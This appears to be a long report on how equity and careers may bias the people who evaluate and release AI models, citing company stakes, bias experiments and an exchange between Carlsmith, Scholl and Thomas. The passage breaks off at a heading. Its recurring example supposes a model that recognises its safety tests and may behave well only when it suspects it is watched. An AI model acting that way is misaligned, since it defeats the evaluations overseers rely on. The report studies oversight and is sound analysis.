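# Money, Careers and Self-Sacrifice in the Decisions of AI Safety Leaders

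## What do the people who decide on AI safety stand to gain or lose?

A safety evaluator at an AI company tests a new model and then has to say whether the company can release it. The evaluator also owns shares in the company, which could lose value if the answer is no. This is a conflict of interest, a situation in which someone's private gain could interfere with the judgement their role requires. Others are in a similar position. Researchers, executives, board members and outside testers all influence whether a company builds, releases or halts an AI system. This report calls the whole group "safety leaders". Many of those inside the leading companies receive a large part of their pay in stock.

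The sums at stake became much larger in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on 19 November at $83 a share. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still private, and investors valued it at $852 billion in March. Both companies were founded by people who thought advanced AI could be dangerous. A researcher who joined one of them to reduce that danger may now hold several million dollars in equity, whose value depends on how well the company's products sell.

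### One evaluator's pay

Suppose the evaluator joined Anthropic in November 2024 and received options on 100,000 shares. Employees often get equity, or ownership in a company, as options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed on the day of the grant, called the exercise price. If the shares are then worth more than the exercise price, the holder keeps the difference. Anthropic's options from 2024 had an average exercise price of $1.30, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, so this grant covered about $130,000 of stock at the time.

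The evaluator's options vest over time, meaning the evaluator earns the right to keep them by staying and forfeits the rest by leaving early. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, joined in the same year with 14 million options, of which a quarter vested after one year and the rest vest monthly over the following three. On Rao's schedule, our evaluator had earned exactly half the grant by the time of the listing.

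Before the listing, even vested shares were hard to sell. Private companies have no open market for their stock, so they occasionally arrange a tender offer, in which staff may sell a limited amount at a set price to investors or the company. In 2025 Anthropic let people with at least two years' service each sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The evaluator, hired the previous November, would not have been eligible.

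Insiders usually can't sell their shares as soon as a company lists. They sign a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a fixed period, typically three to six months. Anthropic's terms were looser. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first trading day, and can sell up to another 35% after the company reports its results for 2026. After that, most of them need a trading plan, a written commitment to sell a number of shares at a set price and date. Many will have to wait 60 days between making the plan and selling, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. An evaluator who learns that a model has failed its tests can't sell the next day (that would be insider trading anyway), so their own report can still affect the value of their shares.

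On the day of the listing the evaluator's position looks roughly like this, before tax, if the 10% and 35% limits apply to the vested half:

| Part of the grant | Shares | Gain at $83 | Gain if the price falls 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vested, saleable on the first day | 5,000 | $0.41m | $0.37m |
| Vested, saleable after the 2026 results | 17,500 | $1.43m | $1.28m |
| Vested, saleable later under a trading plan | 27,500 | $2.25m | $2.02m |
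| Not yet vested | 50,000 | $4.09m | $3.67m |
| Whole grant | 100,000 | $8.17m | $7.34m |

A 10% fall in the share price would cost the evaluator $830,000. Nobody knows how withholding a single release would affect the price, and it might do very little. But a 10% fall is plausible. On its first day of trading, the stock fell 13%, from $111.50 at the open to $97.17 at the close, during a general market sell-off.

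Equity can also give people a reason to be cautious. If a model caused a disaster that brought lawsuits or a ban, the shares would fall much further than 10%, and people who couldn't sell would bear the loss. But a share price only reflects harm that eventually affects the company's finances, and an accident might mostly hurt people who own no shares. A delay also costs shareholders money soon and fairly predictably, while the accident it prevents might never have happened.

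### Anthropic after the listing

Anthropic disclosed its employees' stock awards only in total, so estimates of how the wealth is spread come from outside models. Mint reported after the listing that Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimates that about 5,100 of the roughly 5,300 staff have more than $1 million, about 2,800 have more than $10 million and nearly 600 have more than $100 million. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that only about 2,800 people have at least $1 million. Sacra counts only vested equity, includes former employees and assumes a company value of $1.35 trillion, somewhat below what the $83 price implied. Hill doesn't appear to limit its counts to vested equity. Its broader measure is probably more relevant to someone deciding whether to sign off a model, since that person also stands to lose unvested equity.

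CNBC calculated that Anthropic's employees together held about $232 billion at the listing price, an average of $44 million each, and International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* repeats the figure. On Hill's numbers, only a little over half the staff have more than $10 million, so the median employee has far less than the average.

How much Anthropic employees stand to gain depends mostly on when they joined. Weinberg calculates from the prospectus, in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*, that an employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would now have about $66 million once it vests. Options from 2023 and earlier had an average exercise price of 52 cents. Rank matters less. In May 2024 Anthropic advertised an administrative job, managing calendars and expense claims, with equity as a major part of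 the pay. The safety evaluators with the longest experience of the company, whose opinions presumably carry the most weight, will therefore tend to have the most money at stake.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have by far the most money at stake. Each owns about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (2026), and Weinberg put each stake at more than $20 billion after the first day of trading. They have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. They are also the least able to sell. Their lock-up lasts up to a year, with a window to sell up to 29% of their holdings around the middle of it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. The founders were among the existing shareholders who offered stock in the listing, but that group sold only 23.65 million shares. Even if all of those came from the seven,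 each sold an average of about 1.4% of their stake, for about $280 million.

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* reports that Anthropic told investors its executive equity awards serve to keep its leaders and align their incentives with long-term shareholder value. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees who can choose most of its board as "financially disinterested". Anthropic therefore wants its executives to have a financial stake and its trustees to have none, which suggests that it expects such stakes to have some influence on decisions.

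### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the outsiders

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has the largest personal stake on record in the company. He disclosed in court in May 2026 that it is worth nearly $30 billion and that he put none of his own money into the company, according to AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). The stake is about 3.5% of OpenAI at its $852 billion valuation. Brockman also testified to owning part of Helion, a fusion energy start-up, and shares in the chip maker Cerebras, some of which he held while OpenAI was planning to buy Cerebras chips, according to The Indian Express' *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties*.

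Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, drew a salary of $76,001 in 2024 and holds no direct equity in the company, but he has a financial interest in its business through his other investments. At the end of 2025, his holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI were worth more than $2 billion, including $1.7 billion in Helion, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman held over $2 billion in stakes in OpenAI partner firms*. Helion has no revenue yet, so an agreement to supply OpenAI with power matters a good deal to its value. Altman testified that he recused himself on both sides of Helion's 2024 agreement with OpenAI, and that he had earlier asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion. The value of such a stake depends more on how fast OpenAI expands than on whether one model ships in March or June, so it would weigh more in a decision to stop building than in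 a decision to delay.

The best available figure for ordinary OpenAI staff is average stock pay of $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across about 4,000 people (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). That is a single year's pay, so it isn't comparable to Anthropic's $44 million, which is everything people have accumulated. Mint's *OpenAI staff cashed out 6.6 billion dollars in one day, says report* describes a tender offer in October 2025 in which more than 600 current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of shares, about $11 million each, and around 75 of them reached the $30 million limit. In a second sale in 2026, worth about $7 billion, OpenAI bought the shares with its own money (Walter, 2026, *OpenAI-Aktie*).

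Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so its staff's stock is Alphabet stock, which rises and falls with search and advertising as well as with AI. Postponing one Gemini model should therefore change a DeepMind evaluator's savings by a smaller percentage than postponing a Claude model would change an Anthropic evaluator's. The share price still dominates the finances of those at the top of Alphabet. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had reported pay of $10.9 million in 2025, most of it for personal security, but $213.9 million on a measure that includes changes in the value of unvested shares, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei made $18 million in 2025* (2026). His figures are a poor guide to what the people who test Gemini own.

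Outside evaluators can avoid owning company shares. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be, is funded by donations and promises to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove. Its founder, Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee, sold all her equity in the company to reduce any real or perceived conflict. But METR still depends on AI companies for access to their models and free usage, and an evaluator that publishes a harsh report could put its future access at risk.

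A non-profit can also stand to gain or lose from a company's share price. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI's commercial arm, had an interest in it worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The Foundation's directors don't personally own any of that, but holding back a model would shrink the money they have for grants, and a board can care about that a great deal.

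### Stakes other than shares

Charitable pledges work in a similar way. Anthropic matches the shares that employees pledge to charity with shares of its own. People hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half their vested shares, and Anthropic adds three for each one pledged. Later hires can pledge up to a quarter, and Anthropic adds one for each. If our evaluator pledged the full quarter, 12,500 shares, the match would bring the gift to 25,000 shares, worth about $2.1 million at the listing price. The evaluator would no longer gain personally from those shares, but a lower price would mean less money for a cause the evaluator presumably cares about. The evaluator could find it easier to be swayed by that than by greed.

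Careers are also at stake, because only a few companies build the most capable models and a researcher who falls out with one has few comparable places to work. Fortune (2026) reported that some applicants spend more than $4,000 on private coaching to get through Anthropic's hiring process. People can also face legal risk after they leave. Barnes signed a general release on leaving OpenAI that contained a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Barnes later learned from legal advice that it was unlikely to be enforceable.

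### Which decisions, and at what price

These stakes bear on several different decisions, and the cost of the cautious choice varies a lot between them. A safety leader may have to decide:

- whether to approve a release
- whether to ask for a delay while more tests run
- whether to publish a worrying result
- whether to speak out in public
- whether to resign

For our evaluator, refusing to approve the model costs $830,000 if the share price drops by 10%, and nothing if it doesn't. Resigning in protest on the day of the listing costs about $4.1 million for certain, because half the grant hasn't vested. Approving the model and keeping quiet costs no money, at least in the short run.

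Staff across Anthropic also stand to lose money by leaving. On 30 September the company's option holders had $119 billion of paper gains, of which about $73 billion had vested. They would forfeit the remaining $46 billion or so if they all left. Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, said that very few people leave Anthropic and that staff understand what they could give up by going, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*. Money already cashed out makes it easier to leave. Someone who took $11 million out of OpenAI in October 2025 can afford to resign on principle much more easily than a colleague with the same amount still unvested. A person's total wealth is therefore often less useful to know than how much of it they would lose by saying no or leaving.

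### Stake, judgement and action

People who argue about money in AI safety tend to confuse three questions: whether someone has a stake, whether it changes their judgement, and whether it changes what they do after making that judgement.

Public records show in most cases whether a leader has a stake. Company filings and court exhibits settled the question for Anthropic's founders, Brockman and Altman.

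The effect of a financial stake on judgement is harder to detect. Suppose the new model passes nearly all its tests but shows some signs of having recognised that it was being tested. An evaluator who owns shares in the company finds the results reassuring, while another doesn't, and both are reading them honestly. If the first would have been worried without the shares, that is motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence, often without noticing, in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. No financial filing can reveal it, and the evaluator may be unable to tell either. To detect it, researchers need to compare how people with and without a stake judge the same evidence.

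Personal stakes can also affect what people do after they have reached a judgment. An evaluator might correctly conclude, without any self-deception, that a model is unsafe, and then sign the approval anyway or soften the report. The useful evidence in such a case is a record of what the evaluator believed at the time, compared with what they did.

Keeping the questions separate rules out some quick arguments on both sides. The argument that Brockman's decisions are corrupt because he has $30 billion skips two steps, each of which needs its own evidence. Replying that a leader is sincere doesn't help much either, because sincere people are the ones in whom motivated reasoning would go unnoticed.

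People with a financial stake sometimes act against it. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, with about $700,000 of vested shares that he can't sell until OpenAI has gone public and a lock-up period has ended. Roytburg (2026) reported in *‘I’m just stuck’* that the next morning Ho publicly told his former colleagues that the leading AI companies were overvalued and advised them to sell if they could. The same month, according to Weinberg, some of Anthropic's early employees signed a petition asking the US government to lead an effort to pace AI development, although slower development might well make their shares worth less. These cases show that equity doesn't silence everyone, but not how often it does, because reporters wouldn't learn of an employee who had the same doubts and kept them private.

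## Does a financial stake change people's judgement?

Researchers can test whether a financial stake changes people's judgement by giving everyone the same evidence and randomly assigning who profits from which conclusion. The groups will be alike on average in character and experience, so if their answers differ, the likely reason is the stake or the role that came with it. Researchers usually can't do this in real companies, because people choose their jobs and boards choose how to pay them. But the stakes in experiments are tiny, often a few dollars, so studies of real companies are still useful.

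### Experiments that assign people a side

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues asked pairs of people to act out a lawsuit, with one randomly assigned to be the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Both read the same case file, guessed what a judge who had read the same material awarded, and then tried to negotiate a settlement. Plaintiffs tended to guess higher awards than defendants did. In one version, pairs who learned their sides before reading the file failed to settle 28% of the time, compared with 6% for pairs who learned them afterwards. Babcock and Loewenstein concluded in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997) that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information. People who already know their side seem to give more weight, as they read, to the facts that help it. The paper also reviews a field study in which teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania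 showed a similar bias about what was fair.

Varying when people learn of their financial interest can also help separate self-deception from plain greed. Gneezy and colleagues, in *Bribing the Self* (2020), paid advisers a commission for recommending one of two investments to a client. Some advisers learned which investment carried the commission before they compared the two, and others learned it afterwards. Those who learned early recommended the commissioned investment more often. Greed alone would not explain this difference, since the commission was the same, which suggests that some of them needed a chance to persuade themselves first.

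A financial stake can sway even experienced professionals. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms five hypothetical cases that the accounting rules didn't clearly settle. Half the auditors read that the company under audit had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second group 21%. If the role made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 27. The auditors' own estimates of the right figures differed in the same direction, but not by a statistically significant amount.

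These auditors had reason to be on guard. They had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice. Their answers also did not affect their pay. The role's effect might well be larger in ordinary work. Still, both groups rejected most of the accounts, so the role probably changed only some of the close judgements.

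The auditors might have knowingly favoured a client. Moore and colleagues tested for this in a second experiment, with 112 members of the public in groups of four. Two people in each group played the buyer and seller of a fictional company, and the other two acted as their agents. The agents first advised their own side. Then each wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see, and earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of the experts' figure of $14 million. Agents who had merely exaggerated for their client's benefit should have stopped doing so, but sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

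The experimenters also asked the agents how much their role had shifted their private valuation. Sellers' agents thought it had raised theirs by $0.89 million, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million. Together, these estimates explain about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap between the two sides. In a third experiment, with another 112 people, the gap was $5.2 million and the agents' estimates explained about $1.8 million of it. The agents realised they were biased but badly underestimated how much. In the third experiment, 57% of the agents also bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts', but only 25% of the valuations were that close.

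In the second experiment, how agents were paid had no significant effect on their private valuations. Some earned a flat $9, some earned more the better the price was for their client, and some could hope for up to $10 of future business. Agents on the flat fee had nothing to gain from a biased valuation and could lose a $3 bonus through it, but their valuations were still biased. Being on someone's side seems to have been enough. This is weak evidence that money doesn't matter, because the 56 agents were split across six combinations of side and pay, with about nine in each, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Moore and colleagues suggest that money may also give people an obvious excuse for arguing a client's case, so they don't need to believe it.

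If these results hold for AI companies, selling every share would not make an evaluator neutral, because they would still work for the company.

### How a stake changes a conclusion

In the earlier example, an evaluator's model passed nearly all its tests but showed some signs of having recognised them as tests. The evaluator's shares could affect what happens next in several ways.

A financial stake could affect which evidence an evaluator looks for. With a week left, the evaluator could build a more realistic test that the model is less likely to recognise, or collect more examples of good behaviour on the existing tests. Both are reasonable, but the new test is much more likely to turn up bad news. Drug companies have a similar choice when they design trials. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of clinical trials, in which most industry-funded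 trials compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, another of the sponsor's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. Researchers could run such a trial honestly without finding out that a competitor's drug is better.

The shares could also affect how strictly the evaluator checks unwelcome evidence. Suppose a single run of some test catches a dangerous model 80% of the time. The evaluator accepts a clean result at once, but reruns the test after a bad one and, if the second run is clean, dismisses the first as a glitch. If the runs are independent, a dangerous model now passes 36% of the time instead of 20%, because the first run misses it 20% of the time and the second run clears it in a fifth of the remaining 80%. The evaluator hasn't done anything obviously wrong, since rerunning a test after a surprising result is normally good practice, but they find only bad results surprising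 and so never recheck the clean ones.

The same evidence can be open to more than one interpretation. The signs that the model recognised the tests might mean that it behaves well only when it suspects a test, or they might mean very little. A financial stake can determine which interpretation feels natural. Economists have found in many experiments that people act more selfishly when a situation is ambiguous enough for them to justify doing so to themselves.

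And the evaluator may simply approve a model they believe is unsafe, for the money.

Honest self-examination would catch open self-interest, because the evaluator knows whether they believed what they signed. It works badly for bias they aren't aware of. An evaluator who looks back over the week will find a sensible reason for each choice, such as that the new test would have taken too long or that the bad run looked like a glitch. To detect the bias, they would need to know what they would have done without the shares, which they can't learn from memory. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) offers a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

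### Sponsored medical research

Medicine has by far the most field data on this. For Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, Lundh and colleagues collected 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies (*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*). The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if half of the other studies favoured a product, about 64% of sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the results and low for the conclusions.

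The reviewers had only four papers on reports of harm, which are the closest thing in this research to an AI safety evaluation. The confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsorship might make favourable findings about harm anywhere from about a third less common to nearly three times as common.

The pattern doesn't appear everywhere. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies of sponsorship in surgery, of which five showed a significant association with positive results and six didn't. Most of the 11 drew on an arbitrary selection of journals or trials, so neither group is very reliable. In nutrition the association looks much stronger. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, describes an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds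 of a favourable outcome were four to eight times higher when the manufacturer had funded the work. None of the 16 intervention studies that industry alone had paid for reported an unfavourable result, against seven of the other 19. (Odds ratios come out larger than Cochrane's risk ratios for the same data, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.)

Biased judgement may not be the only reason sponsored trials have better results. Companies probably prefer to fund trials of products that have already done well in earlier studies, which would lead to better results even if everyone involved were objective. Companies may also leave bad results unpublished. And sponsors have marketing departments, so we can't tell from a favourable paper what any individual scientist believed.

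One of Cochrane's smaller findings avoids some of these problems. Conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies than in others, with a ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98). Sponsors choosing promising drugs can't easily explain this, because the comparison starts from whatever results each study got. It looks more like a difference in how people interpreted and presented their data, although the finding rests on only six papers. The standard checklist for bias mostly didn't detect this. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on nearly every item, and better on blinding (keeping participants or researchers from knowing who got which treatment). An AI company could likewise run its tests carefully and still describe the results too favourably.

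### Executives' options and product safety

Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak studied decisions more like the release of an AI model. They followed 386 chief executives of food, consumer-goods and health-care companies from 2004 to 2011. They measured how much of each executive's pay came as stock options over two years, then counted product recalls in the following year (Gilroy, 2015, *Throwing caution to the wind*). Executives with more of their pay in options had more recalls. Some recalls involved products that could cause serious harm or death (Morgenson, 2015, *Safety Suffers as Stock Options Propel Executive Pay Packages*). Moving from 25% to 75% of pay in options raised the probability of a recall by 35% (Chandler, 2016, *Stock options*).

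Measuring pay before the recalls rules out the recalls as a cause of the pay, but selection could still explain the link. A board that wants a bold strategy might hire a bold chief executive and also pay in options, and the executive's boldness, rather than the options, could cause the recalls.

Chircop, Tarsalewska and Trzeciakiewicz (2024), in *CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct*, partly got around this problem. They looked at health, safety and labour violations at 1,916 American companies from 2000 to 2018, and at how much each chief executive stood to gain from a more volatile share price. Stock options create this incentive because their holder profits from a big rise in the price but doesn't bear the loss from a big fall. In 2005 a new accounting rule made companies count stock-based pay as an expense, and many cut back on options for reasons unrelated to safety.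 Violations then became fewer and less severe where the rule had reduced these incentives. The researchers traced the link between the incentives and violations to lower spending on safety and heavier workloads for staff.

The effect is small. A one-standard-deviation increase in the incentive was associated with 6.7% more violations, or about one extra violation every 37 years for the average company, which had 0.406 violations a year. Other research on the same rule change is mixed. *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe* reports that the most affected companies cut their total risk by 8%, but Chircop and colleagues cite an earlier team that found little evidence of safer investment or financing. They also cite work on socially irresponsible behaviour more broadly, which found a link with executives' incentives before 2007 but not afterwards.

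These findings are about options that encourage gambling, but much of the equity at AI companies doesn't encourage it. If an option's exercise price equals today's share price, its holder gains if the price rises and loses only a hoped-for profit if it falls. Our evaluator's options already carry a large gain that a disaster could wipe out, so they work almost exactly like ordinary shares. Wowak told Gilroy that shares arguably give executives a more balanced view of risk, though the team didn't study shares. The recall study therefore applies more to a new recruit with freshly granted options than to Anthropic's early staff.

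### Staff options and silence

Most people who see a safety problem aren't chief executives, and they have to decide whether to report it. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, studied 663 companies that shareholders sued for false financial reporting between 1996 and 2011. During the alleged misreporting, these companies granted ordinary staff about 15% more options than they had before it, and about 50% more than other companies did, according to figures in Posner (2016). Companies where an employee blew the whistle had granted options on 1.37% of their shares in that period, compared with 2.44% at companies where no employee did.

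Call and colleagues think that options discourage employees from speaking up, and that managers may grant options partly for that purpose. They admit that their evidence is circumstantial, because they couldn't observe anyone's motives. Sloan (2016), in a published *Discussion* of the paper, agreed that the evidence was circumstantial and called it "puzzling in several respects". Buying silence this way seems expensive, because to influence the few employees who know something, the company has to pay thousands who don't. A less sinister explanation is that fast-growing companies with overvalued shares both grant a lot of options and feel pressure to inflate their results.

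Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, tested something close to that explanation. They found that companies manipulated their reported earnings more as they gave ordinary staff more options, and that neither overvaluation nor a shortage of cash accounted for it. The link was weaker where others monitored the company more closely. This makes it more plausible that options make staff more tolerant of misconduct, but it doesn't show that options keep them from reporting it.

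In *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson asked 211 participants what they would do on discovering a fraud. They varied whether the participants' options would vest soon and whether the options were currently worth anything. Among participants close to vesting, those with valuable options were more willing to report the fraud than those whose options were worthless. The researchers suggest that people with something to lose want to stop the fraud before it does more damage. They also found a more self-interested explanation, as half of the participants who held options said that on discovering the fraud they would sell if they could, which would be illegal. These were stated intentions in a made-up situation, where participants risked nothing by saying they would report.

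Whether people can sell their shares seems to matter. *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018) found in an experiment that managers who held unrestricted stock were less willing to report trouble than those who held restricted stock. Someone who can't sell will still own the shares when the trouble comes out, and so has a reason to deal with it early. The lock-ups and trading plans at Anthropic could have a similar effect.

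An employee in one of Call's companies might have recognised the fraud at once and decided not to risk their job, so these studies show more about how people act on their judgements than about how they form them.

### Larger stakes and great wealth

The evidence is mixed on whether a larger financial stake biases people more. In the field studies, larger option holdings were associated with more recalls, more violations and less whistleblowing, but in Moore's experiment the pay scheme made no detectable difference. Both results could be right, because taking a side may produce much of the self-deception, with money adding little, while open self-interest may grow with the reward. None of these studies compares people with very different sums at stake in the same decision, so we can't assume that a $10 million stake creates ten times as much bias as a $1 million stake.

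People also argue the opposite, that being very rich makes it easier to be honest. Economists usually assume that an extra dollar matters less to a richer person, and often use a simple version in which losing the same percentage of wealth is equally bad for everyone. On that assumption, a person's independence depends on what share of their wealth a decision puts at risk. If our evaluator and a billionaire co-founder both own almost nothing but Anthropic stock, a 10% fall in its price costs each of them about 10% of their wealth, so the co-founder is no freer than the evaluator. Someone with $8 million in index funds and $800,000 in Anthropic shares would lose less than 1%.

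So selling shares and diversifying should increase a person's independence far more than getting richer does. The assumption may not hold for billionaires, who can't spend most of their money on themselves. But they may still want it for influence or charity, and it isn't obvious that those motives bias people's judgement less.

The recall study is the closest thing to field evidence on this. Wowak told Gilroy that founders who ran their own companies were "more or less immune" to the effect of options, and Chandler's source adds that chief executives with ten or more years in the job didn't seem affected either. Founders are often rich, so wealth may have protected them, but other explanations fit equally well. Morgenson notes that founders and long-serving executives tend to own a lot of shares and may feel that their reputations depend on the company's conduct. Wowak suggested that founders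 care more about protecting their companies than about large payouts. All of these would make a founder careful about a recall, which hurts the company, but they give much less reason to expect the same care about a danger that falls mainly on people outside it.

### What carries over to AI safety

The findings about ambiguity should carry over best to AI evaluation. Moore and colleagues had to pick carefully to find cases that the accounting rules didn't settle, but AI evaluators face ambiguous cases all the time. They often have to predict how a model will behave in situations that no test has reproduced, based on behaviour that has several innocent explanations. That leaves a lot of room to choose convenient tests, explain away bad runs and prefer the reassuring interpretation.

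Having several evaluators doesn't solve the problem if they all own the same stock. Averaging their judgements reduces random errors, but not a bias they all share, however many people the company asks. Experience may not correct that bias either. Auditors who approve false accounts may discover their mistake when the company collapses. But if a company releases a model with a 5% chance of causing a disaster, 95% of the time there will be no disaster, and the people who approved the release will feel they were right.

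The sizes of these effects, such as the gap between 29% and 21% among Moore's auditors or Cochrane's ratio of 1.27, don't carry over to the release of an AI model. The sums are very different, and so are the people. Experimenters assigned their subjects to sides at random, while many safety researchers chose their jobs because they were already worried about AI. That could make them harder to sway, but it could also give them a further reason to believe that the company is careful, since otherwise they would have to ask why they joined it. Moore's agents also risked only a $3 bonus if they got the valuation wrong, whereas an evaluator who thinks a model could kill people has a strong reason to be right.

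Critics of the AI companies can be biased too, even if they own no shares. Moore's flat-fee agents had no financial reason to be biased, but became biased just from acting for one side. A campaigner who has argued for years that AI is dangerous could read the same ambiguous test result too pessimistically, and would probably also underestimate the error.

Outsiders should discount the judgement of someone with a financial stake more heavily when the call was close. Moore's auditors still rejected 71% of the accounts when they believed that the company had hired them, so a stake in the outcome needn't stop people from recognising a clear failure. An evaluator's $8 million in shares is no reason to doubt their report that a model failed a test badly. But if they report that some worrying signs are probably harmless, it would be sensible to ask someone who owns no shares and doesn't work there.

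## Has equity changed decisions at AI companies?

No AI company is publicly known to have repeated the auditor experiment on its own staff. The evidence comes from a few episodes in which people with a lot of equity explained themselves in public, signed a letter or testified under oath. All are messy, but they rule out some of the simpler explanations of how money affects decisions.

### Should someone who shapes Claude own Anthropic shares?

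Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he wrote about how advanced AI might end in catastrophe. In November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character and the written principles behind it. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he estimated that the technology Anthropic builds has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He also thought Anthropic should perhaps drop out of the AI race on its own at some point, and he wished he were more confident that it would.

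Carlsmith listed equity among the things that could distort his views or behaviour. He planned to arrange his life so that he could comfortably afford both to leave Anthropic and to have its shares lose their value.

Adam Scholl, who wrote *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (2024), asked in the comments why Carlsmith was comfortable taking equity at all. If Carlsmith's work on Claude suggested that further training or a release was unsafe, he could lose a huge sum by saying so. Carlsmith had mentioned that he already owned shares in other AI companies. Scholl thought risk evaluators should ideally sell those too, but considered shares in their own employer much worse, because employees have far more influence over their own company's value.

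This worry applies even to people who aren't greedy. Another commenter wondered whether someone whose judgement money could sway was right for the job. The reply was that it will rarely be obvious that humanity's survival depends on a particular decision, and that even honourable people tend to rationalise when the facts are unclear. The experiments on ambiguous evidence support that reply.

Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, made the best case that equity has not influenced decisions. Thomas owns equity, has made a legally binding pledge to give half of it to charity and expects to donate most of the rest. Thomas couldn't recall ever thinking about the shares while arguing inside the company for something that would cost it money. Thomas also reasoned that someone motivated by the shares would have put more effort into reducing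 their taxes than Thomas did.

A commenter objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not thinking about the money is poor evidence that it has no effect. Thomas agreed that this was a risk and that readers were entitled not to believe the denial. Moore's agents noticed only a small part of their own bias, so the objection seems right to me about introspection.

The point about taxes is better evidence because it concerns what Thomas does. But many people neglect their taxes, and they could still interpret a test result too optimistically.

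Thomas's most interesting argument is that many Anthropic employees want to give their shares to causes like the ones Thomas supports, so Thomas would want the company to prosper even without owning any of it. Thomas estimates that 99% of that incentive would remain. If so, making one employee give up their shares would achieve little. But the argument implies a larger conflict of interest, because an employee who cares about those causes has a stake in whatever part of the staff's $232 billion goes to them, and can't sell that stake.

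In another discussion, Thomas called it extremely implausible that Anthropic's leaders were deceiving staff in pursuit of profit, partly because so many employees had quit OpenAI in protest over such behaviour. Thomas found it much more plausible that well-meaning leaders held some biased beliefs, or reported things in self-serving ways without feeling that they were being deceptive. Scholl worries about much the same thing, so the two mostly disagree about how much of the bias comes from equity. Thomas attributes far more of it to colleagues and surroundings.

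Carlsmith conceded much of Scholl's point. He wrote that equity could bias a safety evaluation and make the best choice for a shareholder differ from the best choice for the world. He thought refusing equity would go far towards solving the problem, although an employee might also keep quiet to protect a cash salary. But he wasn't willing to turn down that much money casually. He wanted it partly for donations and partly for himself, including for security, his own projects and helping his family.

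He was also unsure what rule would be best for everyone. If only safety staff gave up their equity, and the company didn't replace it with cash, safety jobs would pay much less than jobs making models more capable. Researchers who care about both safety and money might then avoid safety work.

Carlsmith therefore decided to accept the shares for now. He would give them up, or find some other way to reduce the conflict, if he came to weigh the pros and cons differently, or if his influence at Anthropic or the wider state of AI changed enough. But Carlsmith has to judge whether any of this has happened, and the shares could affect that judgement too. A condition that other people could check, such as gaining a formal say over releases, would be safer.

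No one in the exchange described a specific decision that equity had or hadn't changed. OpenAI's staff had faced such a decision two years earlier, when a large share sale was weeks away.

### The OpenAI letter of November 2023

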